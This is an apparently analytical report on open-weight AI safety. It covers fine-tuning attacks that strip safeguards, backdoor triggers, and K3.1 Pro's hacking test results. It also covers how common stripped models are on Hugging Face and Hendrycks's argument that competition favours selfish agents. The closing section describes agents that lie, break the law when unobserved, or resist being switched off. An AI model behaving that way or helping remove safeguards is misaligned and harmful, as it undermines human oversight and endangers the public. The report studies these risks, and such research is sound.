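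Material on biological weapons may be easier to filter out than material on hacking because biological weapons depend more on particular facts that appear in relatively few documents. The timing of the filtering also differed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot filtered only the later stages and built on K3, which had already been trained. Filtering hacking material from the start might therefore work better than Moonshot's filtering did. It would also be more expensive, because the developer would have to train a new base model, and it could damage the programming skills that make the model worth buying.

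Like OpenAI, Moonshot defended its release partly by comparing the model with existing ones. According to Maier, the company's principle is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it claimed that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software for flaws. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro easily meets the "no worse than existing models" standard, but that standard offers little protection if it allows the release of a model that can exploit four-fifths of a set of real software flaws.

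AISI has since tested the model independently. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated company networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026 under restricted access. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

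Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and nobody was defending the networks, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. They are still relevant to Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models. It does, but in these tests it matched a closed model released only about four months earlier.

AISI did not have to remove any safeguards, because the model did not refuse a single hacking task. NIST, the US standards agency, published joint British and American tests of its predecessor, K3, whose safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks, although K3 was much less capable. On average it completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3.1 Pro had practically no safety gap in AISI's tests, since an attacker had no refusals to remove. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance also had a small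 gap, but that was because they lacked the dangerous knowledge. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the model is also weak without its safeguards.

### Tamper-resistant training and its limits

Some researchers have tried to make the safeguards themselves harder to remove. Circuit breaking is one method. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal processing to provoke bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presented a third, TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model.

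The practical question about each of these methods is how much fine-tuning it withstands. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the tests that other researchers had run and concluded that fine-tuning consistently undid existing methods within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. At the speed of their own attack, 300 steps would take about half an hour on two chips. They left TAR out of their experiments because two other teams had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and less capable. (Steps are only a rough measure, since studies differ in how much text the model processes in each one.)

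The later tests differ from the claims partly because a defence's inventors choose which attacks to try. An attacker can change the training data or the size of each adjustment to the weights until something works. TamperBench, a 2026 testing framework, is designed to correct for this by running the same set of attacks on different models and searching for the settings at which each attack does the most damage. This makes results comparable, but a defence that passes is only known to withstand the attacks in the set.

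The same caution applies to Deep Ignorance's figure of 10,000 steps, which comes from its own attacks on its own defence. Deep Ignorance says other attacks would probably extract more. Still, it ran a longer attack than any of the earlier studies it compared, and its method has an advantage whatever the exact number, because the attacker still has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

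AI assistance is likely to make tampering easier by reducing the skill needed. Removing a model's safeguards used to require someone who could write and debug training software. Moonshot's launch post describes K3.1 Pro building a simulator of human walking and the software for training and evaluating its controller. A model that can do this can probably help its user fine-tune another model.

AI can also help attackers obtain training data, the obstacle in which O'Brien and colleagues place most hope. OpenAI used o3 to create exercises for the harmful version of gpt-oss. An attacker could likewise use an unfiltered open model to write training data for a filtered one, or simply use the unfiltered model. Filtering one model is therefore of limited use if another of similar ability is unfiltered. Some evidence suggests that synthetic training data is hard to get right. When O'Brien and colleagues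 had Claude rewrite the biology documents with false information, hoping to confuse an attacker's model, training on the rewritten documents worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's scores. But teaching a model facts, as an attacker would want to do, may be easier than teaching it falsehoods.

### What still works after release

Of the methods in these cases, removing knowledge from the training data is the most effective once anyone can modify the model. It works when the danger depends on specialised facts and the developer removes nearly all of them, but works poorly when the danger comes from a general skill that customers want.

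Filtering also seems not to work for a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which other teams filtered toxic or harmful text from the training data. After safety training, some of the filtered models were easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for a tendency such as toxicity, which doesn't require precise knowledge. They did not study honesty, but deception also seems to be a tendency. A model could learn what a lie is from almost any novel, and nobody could remove every example. Honesty in an open model therefore still depends on later users not training against it.

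Refusal training still has some value because many people never modify the models they download. Tamper-resistant training may deter casual users, but developers should ignore it when estimating what a capable attacker could do.

Worst-case testing helps a developer decide whether to publish a model, without changing the model itself. If the harmful version is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or filter the training data. The method is useful for weapons and hacking, where developers don't know how capable an attacker could make the model. It is less useful for honesty, because earlier experiments have shown that a little training can make a model deceptive.

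Once the weights are public, the same tests can still show everyone else how long they have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its test of K3.1 Pro suggested that the gap had stayed roughly the same. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

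## The July 2026 open letter: what open weights add to and take from safety research

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and 21 other companies, investors and industry groups published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Much of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also argued that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", which is nearly the opposite of what the mootness claim implies.

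### Why the companies wrote it, and who signed

Eight days earlier, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The announcement rattled investors, and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). The Trump administration also considered sanctions against Chinese companies it accused of distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's outputs. The dispute began before anyone could download K3, because Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

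OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading American developers of closed models, were not on the original list of signatories, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), so news reports differ on whether OpenAI signed depending on when they were published. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI, which took part in Deep Ignorance. Anthropic was still not listed.

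OpenAI's signature may have been less of a change of mind than it looked. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios at the time that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, and OpenAI had published gpt-oss the year before.

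Most of the companies involved have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that OpenAI may fear the government deciding which models it can offer. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a ban would protect it from competition. Because companies on both sides have a financial interest, their motives are a poor guide to who is right about safety.

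### Anthropic's position

On 27 July, Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists and criminals, because the ban would probably not apply to them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, a risk he considers the same whether or not the weights are published. He called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

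Amodei also disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, though the signatories had hedged the first claim with "may". Amodei gave a counterexample from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years.

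Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post calls the statement ambiguous because it supports only models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry expected open models to become dangerous at hacking within a year. K3.1 Pro arguably became that dangerous by the autumn. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails the mandatory tests. If its developer could not publish it, the policy would rule out the most capable open-weight models without banning the category. A commentary in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that this is no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk.

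### Weights are not source code

The signatories base much of their safety argument on open-source software. When a program's source code is public, any programmer can read it. One person finds a security flaw, another fixes it, and users install the corrected version. Much of the internet runs on software maintained this way.

The comparison partly holds, because anyone can test an open-weight model for as long as they like and check the developer's claims about it. Outsiders can also attack it with the same tools a criminal would use, a test that Tse and colleagues consider more realistic than probing a closed model through its interface.

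But nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. If someone has trained a model to drop its safeguards when given a secret phrase, as Qi and colleagues did, no single line contains the phrase, because its effect is spread over a huge set of numbers. Developers also usually keep the training data and code private, so outsiders cannot trace a fault to its origin. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, describe open-weight models as "usable yet not scrutinizable". In this respect, weights are closer to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing the code it was made from.

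Repairs to a model are also less precise than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can usually replace one faulty line without affecting the rest of the program, but correcting a model normally means training it further, and even harmless training can weaken other behaviour.

The comparison with open-source software holds for flaws that harm the model's operator, such as one that lets strangers trick a customer-service model into revealing private records, but not for flaws in guardrails meant to restrain the operator. A web server's owner has every reason to fix a security flaw because it endangers the owner, whereas a flaw in a model's guardrails mainly endangers other people, and the operator may be the one exploiting it. In that case, publishing the flaw helps the operator exploit it and doesn't get it fixed.

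The signatories also argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. This is reasonable in computer security. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines to search its software for flaws without sending patient data to anyone, though it still has to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Amodei's biological example is harder to answer, because a software update can't protect people from a virus.

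### What researchers gain

Companies that sell access to a closed model typically return its answers and little about how it produced them, so researchers who study the inside of a model need the weights. Cao and colleagues, for example, could not have run their probes for harmful requests on a closed model. Their probes kept detecting these requests even when the model failed to refuse them. This suggests that a company that fine-tunes an open model could use a similar probe as an alarm, although it would not protect the public from operators who switch it off.

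Open weights also let outsiders measure how well safeguards survive tampering. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). OpenAI could run its worst-case tests on gpt-oss before release because it had the weights, and releasing them let people with no stake in the company attempt the same tests.

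Some important safety research doesn't need open weights. The best-known experiment on emergent misalignment used GPT-4o, a closed model. But Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on open models to find out how common the effect was and how to prevent it.

Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment years later. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and about a third used one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models included the exact version, so even a reader with access to the right product may not know which version the researchers tested. The papers cover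 the whole field, but safety researchers who use closed models face the same retirements.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open-weight models where they can, and reviewers to demand a justification for closed ones. Studies of an open model can be replicated because its developer cannot alter or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, which also makes a dangerous release permanent. Companies could provide some of the same benefit by keeping retired closed models available to researchers, though researchers would still need the company's permission.

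Open models also give people outside the leading companies something to learn on. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, analysed 21 million scientific articles and found that, of the papers using only one family of language models, the share using an open-weight family reached 44 per cent in 2026. Chinese models accounted for the recent growth, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The immediate effect of losing them might be modest outside China, since Dunivin estimates that they appear in about 9 per cent of papers with no Chinese link, half the share of other open models. The effect would grow if researchers continued to move away from Western companies' open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models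 is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

A laboratory that has a model's weights may still be unable to afford to run it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) cites the objection that even the most open releases require a data centre's worth of computing for serious research. Dong and colleagues found that the median open-weight model in the papers they studied had 8 billion weights, and that work on models above 70 billion was concentrated in fewer institutions. Some safety problems, such as emergent misalignment, may appear mainly in large models, so a university group working with an 8-billion-weight model could easily miss them.

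### What developers give up

The clearest loss is monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group used Claude to check whether security products could detect its malicious software and to rewrite the software until they couldn't. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with state espionage. It used the case to improve its safeguards and shared what it knew with authorities and other companies where appropriate. If the group had run a downloaded model, no developer would have had logs of its activity.

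But monitoring did not prevent the harm. The same group broke into a North African government authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. In another case, criminals used an AI access key stolen from one of their victims to attack organisations for about three weeks. A group that loses its account can also switch to an open model, so monitoring closed models becomes less useful as open ones improve.

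Developers also lose the ability to correct mistakes in every copy of a model at once. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. They add that labels identifying text or images as AI-generated are easy to avoid. A company can add such labels on its own servers, but someone running the model at home can switch them off or train the model not to add them.

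Finally, releasing a model's weights takes away the ability to withdraw it. In June 2026, an American export-control order restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web reports. Nobody could have switched K3 off worldwide once people had downloaded it.

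This case also supports the signatories' warning about leaving AI in a few hands. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that other models offered the same capability. Whoever can withdraw a dangerous model can also take a useful one away from the people who rely on it. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks it is reasonable to worry about government restrictions after what happened to Fable 5.

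Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models have "no undo button". A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are public. This is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, though waiting also delays the outside research that might reduce the uncertainty.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

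In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected. Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo that closed models have the same weakness when customers can fine-tune them. A rule against publishing weights would not fix that weakness in closed models.

Gomes adds that people who lose access to open models will not stop using AI. They may turn to informal copies or to foreign providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, where their use is harder to see. The main evidence is that one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors despite American export controls, before the Justice Department broke it up. Files are far easier to smuggle than processors, so the prediction is plausible for models that are already public, but the evidence is less relevant to models whose weights have never left the company.

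The reply is that a company offering fine-tuning can screen the training data, log how the customer uses the altered model, and delete that model. Egler (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested how well such screening might work by having an AI agent examine the training data and compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Across more than 1,400 audits, the agent caught 56.2 per cent of the harmful fine-tuning jobs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

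Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 20 are malicious. At those rates, the agent would catch about 11 of the malicious jobs, miss about nine, and flag about 100 honest customers, whom staff would have to review. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, the company could still notice what the remaining attackers asked their models to do, and it could stop offering fine-tuning if the damage were serious.

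*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes that removing safeguards is possible on closed models but "far cheaper and irreversible" on open ones. The early experiments don't support the claim about price, since the attack through OpenAI's service cost only cents. But a company can withdraw a closed model, which it can't do with an open one. Gomes is right that being closed isn't enough to make a model safe, but the fact that safeguards can be removed from both kinds doesn't make releasing them equally risky.

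Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into AI chips, which would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. This proposal shares a problem that Gomes identifies in European regulation, which is that removing guardrails takes too little computing to reach the threshold. A threshold low enough to record such a run would also record the runs of many students and hobbyists. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the feature would stay in use for years.

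### Knowledge and protection

The mootness claim is about the value of safety techniques, which can mean either the knowledge that research produces or the protection people get when someone applies it. Open release can increase the knowledge while reducing the protection. For example, outsiders learned how refusal fails by retraining open models, but because that retraining is easy, refusals offer little protection against a determined user.

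Knowledge gained from open models can protect people even if criminals have copies with the safeguards removed. A bank can use it to check a model it has fine-tuned, and a company with a closed model can adopt a safeguard that academics developed on an open one. But attackers read the same papers, and a study that locates the mechanism behind refusals may also show them what to disable.

The mootness claim is therefore strong for a published model's guardrails when a capable person wants to remove them, but weak for safety research as a whole. The signatories make the opposite mistake when they treat more research as more protection. Someone still has to apply the research, and once a model is public, whoever runs it decides whether to do so.

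The balance also varies by model, because much of the outside research uses small models, while the danger from misuse comes mostly from the most capable ones. Özcan and colleagues propose requiring developers to provide more evidence of safety before publishing a more dangerous model. That would preserve most of the research that universities now do, but outsiders would lose the chance to study problems that appear only in the largest models, unless the companies gave them access some other way.

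## The models on Hugging Face: how common unsafe versions are

If anyone can remove a model's safeguards and unsafe versions have a commercial advantage, unsafe versions ought to be common by now. The best place to check is Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can upload a modified model there, and uploaders often name the model they started from, so researchers can trace how models descend from one another.

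### What changes from parent to child

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models and linked derivatives to their parents. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations. The researchers treated a model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as a kind of DNA. To measure inheritance, they turned each set of labels into a list of numbers that gave more weight to rare terms, then calculated how similar the lists were for different kinds of relative. To measure mutation, they counted how often a label differed between parent and child.

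Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If the changes were random, siblings would be more like the parent than like each other, because each would have changed in a different way. People who modify models therefore tend to change the same things in the same direction.

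Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Some of these changes appear to break the parent's rules. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the same terms. When people replace that licence, they most often choose one with no such conditions. Base models typically listed many languages, while their descendants listed only a few and shifted strongly towards English. A derivative's description page was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had pages that mentioned automatic generation.

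Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends are responses to outside pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But a consistent trend doesn't establish selection, which occurs only if models with a trait have more descendants than models without it. Suppose ten multilingual models have ten derivatives each, and everyone who makes a derivative trains it on English text. The population is now mostly English, although people copied every model equally often. Documentation could likewise have become shorter because software fills in the page by default. A test for selection would compare how many descendants English-only and multilingual models have, and the study did not make that comparison.

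It also did not examine the models' weights or behaviour. If two models have the same labels, the method treats them as identical, even if one helps with fraud and the other refuses. The loss of documentation still matters for safety, because the next person to use a model is less likely to learn how someone changed it.

### How many models have lost their safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Nvidia, which agreed to buy the site that September, put the total at more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The labelled models were therefore about 0.2 per cent of the total.

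That share is misleadingly low, because many of the 3 million models recognise speech, generate images or do other jobs that never involved refusing requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a search that covered only language models and didn't rely on labels alone. The researchers started with a small set of models known to lack safeguards, then used machine learning to infer which others lacked them, based on their ancestry and training data. They found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, or about 1.7 per cent.

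The share is higher still among derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's popular family of chat models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on the site in March 2026. Figures in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) imply that roughly 3,800 pages offered Qwen versions or related files without safeguards at that time, equivalent to a little under 4 per cent of the derivatives.

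Many of these pages are duplicates. 10a Labs found 12,360 pages connected with removing safeguards, but only 3,471 of them offered a newly modified model. Another 8,164 offered compressed copies, which can run on less powerful computers, and three accounts had uploaded about half of those. A language model sorted the pages and nobody checked its accuracy, so the totals are approximate.

The number of unsafe versions is growing quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly stripped models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once free software had made stripping them much easier. The growth shows that more people modify models when doing so takes less skill, which in evolutionary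 terms is a higher mutation rate. It is weak evidence for the selection argument, because stripped models may not be winning users from intact ones.

### Their share of downloads

Downloads should be a better guide than uploads, because a few popular models could matter more than thousands that nobody runs. However, the available figures conflict.

The low estimate comes from the maker of one removal tool, who counted 13 million downloads of more than 3,500 modified versions, as Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* reported in 2026. The tool had been available for about six months, so that is around 2 million a month. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts downloads of models from nine leading developers at about 225 million in February 2026. On these figures, people downloaded about one modified version for every hundred mainstream models.

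*Consiglieres in the Shadow* supports a much higher estimate. Its 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 650 million downloads that the Qwen and Llama families had together reached by September 2025. The study covers more methods and a longer period than the toolmaker's count. It also includes models that never had safeguards to remove, because they were made by training an unguarded base model on examples without refusals. And a few very popular models can dominate an average. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to much higher.

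Unofficial versions in general are popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which used Hugging Face's internal records, attributes 38.7 per cent of downloads to models from users with no known affiliation. That figure covers models of every kind and does not show whether they have safeguards.

### Why the counts mislead

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that bots and automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Many uploads have almost no downloads, and Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer from their count. Six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral.

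Labels also miss models whose safeguards failed by accident. This happened to more than half of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data. Those models were not a random sample of Hugging Face, but even if safeguards failed in a much smaller proportion of the models there, the affected models would far outnumber the labelled ones.

Some models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, help with hacking as released. Someone who wants help with an attack may therefore choose an official version, which a count of modified models would not include.

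### What people use open models for

OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, can measure use directly by counting the tokens each model processes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. By mid-2026, the share handled by Chinese open models alone had passed half (Asplund, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*).

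Most of this use seems to involve models from well-known developers. Over the year to November 2025, models from the ten largest suppliers of open models on OpenRouter processed about 34 trillion tokens, including 14 trillion by DeepSeek's models and nearly 6 trillion by Alibaba's. Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Google were also among the ten. Versions with their safeguards removed may have had some of the remaining traffic, but they were not among the main products.

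Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and creative role-play were especially popular uses. They classified a small sample of requests from consenting users, and their role-play category includes adult material. Someone writing an erotic or violent story has an obvious reason to want fewer refusals, even if they don't want a model that lies or helps with crimes. Such users probably account for some of the demand for stripped models.

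10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for criminal uses of models without safeguards. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious. The others could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37 per cent, followed by security tools and document-processing software at 16 per cent each.

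Both sources miss private use. Someone who runs a stripped model on their own computer sends nothing through OpenRouter and has no need to publish code. People with something to hide have the most reason to run models privately, so these data probably understate criminal use more than ordinary use.

### Businesses that adapt open models

A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese open-weight models. The models are cheap and easy to customise, and they perform nearly as well as the leading American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the investigators' estimate that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site.

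Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had approved 25 Chinese model families for uses costing at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming product, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified it.

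Little is known about whether such companies keep, replace or remove the original safeguards. A customer-service business has good reason to keep them or add its own. But if it tests only how well its customised model summarises calls, it might never notice that fine-tuning had weakened the safeguards. 10a Labs also describes a firm that commissioned a version that refuses almost no requests and sells access to it alongside mainstream models.

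Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to ignore security and safety when a product costs less at the outset (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If he is right, unsafe traits could spread without anyone wanting them, because companies would choose the cheapest capable model whatever its safeguards. But DoorDash said it could replace one deeply embedded model within six months and switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A safety scandal could therefore quickly reduce a model's business use, provided companies knew they were using it.

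### Typical harm and rare disasters

The harm AI does in everyday use, such as by giving bad advice or misleading customers, depends on how much people use each kind of model. Suppose stripped models account for 1 per cent of use and do ten times as much harm per conversation as other models. Total harm is then 9 per cent higher than if nobody used stripped models (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09). If they accounted for 20 per cent of use, total harm would be 2.8 times as high as if nobody used them.

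The OpenRouter data and the toolmaker's count fit the lower figure better, although the high download estimate leaves room for doubt. Most everyday conversations apparently use models trained by their original developers or by businesses with reputations to protect. Honesty training and guardrails in those models therefore still affect most users, even though anyone could remove them. The claim that open weights make safety research moot is weak for typical harm, and accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning may be a bigger problem than deliberate removal of guardrails.

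Unsafe models can also be a small share of the total but a large share of those used for one kind of crime, and the low overall share does not make the victims any safer. Most people use image generators for other purposes, but according to a later update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

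With a rare disaster, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, the share of use hardly matters. What counts is whether at least one person with access to a dangerous model succeeds. If *n* people have access, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a million people have access to the stripped models, and only one in ten million would try to cause a disaster and succeed each year, the chance of a disaster is about 9.5 per cent a year. That chance is the same whether stripped models make up half of all models or one in a thousand.

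A capable attacker doesn't need to find a stripped model. Bot Mutiny reports that the House investigators cite an estimate that removing most of the refusals from one advanced Chinese model cost $4,400. The investigators also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks within days of each other in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model.

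Hosting sites can still reduce the number of people with access to unsafe models. Hugging Face's rules ban models designed for cyberattacks, and in October 2026 it removed one that its maker had advertised for that purpose. But a model is not designed for cyberattacks merely because its safeguards have been removed, and Stokel-Walker found that many similar models remained. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering such models to everyone. In the example above, cutting access from a million people to 100,000 would lower the yearly chance of disaster to about 1 per cent if everyone were equally dangerous. The real benefit would be smaller, because the people most able to cause a disaster are also the most able to modify a model without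 help.

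## Hendrycks's argument that competition selects selfish AI systems

The selection argument predicts what will happen over many generations of copying, so the number of unsafe models on Hugging Face today cannot settle it. The best-known version is a March 2023 paper by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It starts from two premises: natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may become the main force deciding which AI systems gain influence. If both are right, the most influential systems will probably be selfish even if many developers try to prevent it.

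Hendrycks imagines two futures. In the happier one, a single careful company discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough that nobody builds a rival, so its staff's good intentions shape almost every system. In the other, which he thinks more likely, AI improves gradually and many companies adapt it to their own purposes. For example, a firm stops checking its AI's advertisements after a year of success. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire people, because its competitors are doing the same.

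### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, new individuals must resemble the ones they come from, and some kinds must leave more successors than others. None requires genes, so the conditions can apply to anything people copy.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, since customers adapt them differently, developers build new ones from old ones, and people adopt accurate, cheap ones more often. Buyers also have a reason to use several systems at once, since a varied group usually makes fewer errors than any one of its members. Inheritance only requires a new system to resemble an earlier one. For example, Google's Chrome was so successful that Microsoft abandoned Internet Explorer and based its next browser on the same technology.

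The speed of this process depends on how quickly generations pass. Hendrycks expects that if AI systems eventually design their own successors, many generations could pass in a few minutes.

These conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them proves little about danger. Hendrycks's examples of things that evolve include car designs, musical genres and legal systems, and he suggests that fairer and more efficient legal systems tend to survive. He replies that AI systems, unlike cars, can act on their own and compete with people. Those abilities would make a bad outcome worse, but they do not show that selection favours harmful traits.

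### Selfishness without intent

Biologists call behaviour selfish if it helps an organism spread its genes at the expense of others, whatever the organism wants or feels. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would become rare, since lions with that gene would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks uses the word in the same sense for AI. In his lecture slides, it covers both egoism, which favours the system itself, and nepotism, which favours other systems like it.

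By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know that people exist. A chatbot has also behaved selfishly if it is so charming that its users protest when the company tries to retire it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also counts AI as selfish when it helps people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand, because people then have less control over those successors.

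This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. AI that replaces typists may well spread, but this does not show that fraudulent AI will. The prediction is most worrying for systems that deceive people, resist being switched off or accumulate power, and it needs a separate argument that competition selects for each of those traits.

### Why fewer constraints may be an advantage

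Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. Such opportunities may be rare, but Hendrycks argues that an agent with more options will generally outperform one with fewer. Its owner then earns more, and other firms copy it.

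Similar reasoning applies to other constraints. An honest agent cannot win a contract by lying about its abilities. People will switch off an agent more often if doing so is easy and interrupts nothing important. Agents that lie or are hard or disruptive to switch off could therefore spread without anyone wanting those traits, as long as the people who choose which agents to copy can see an agent's results but not how it achieved them.

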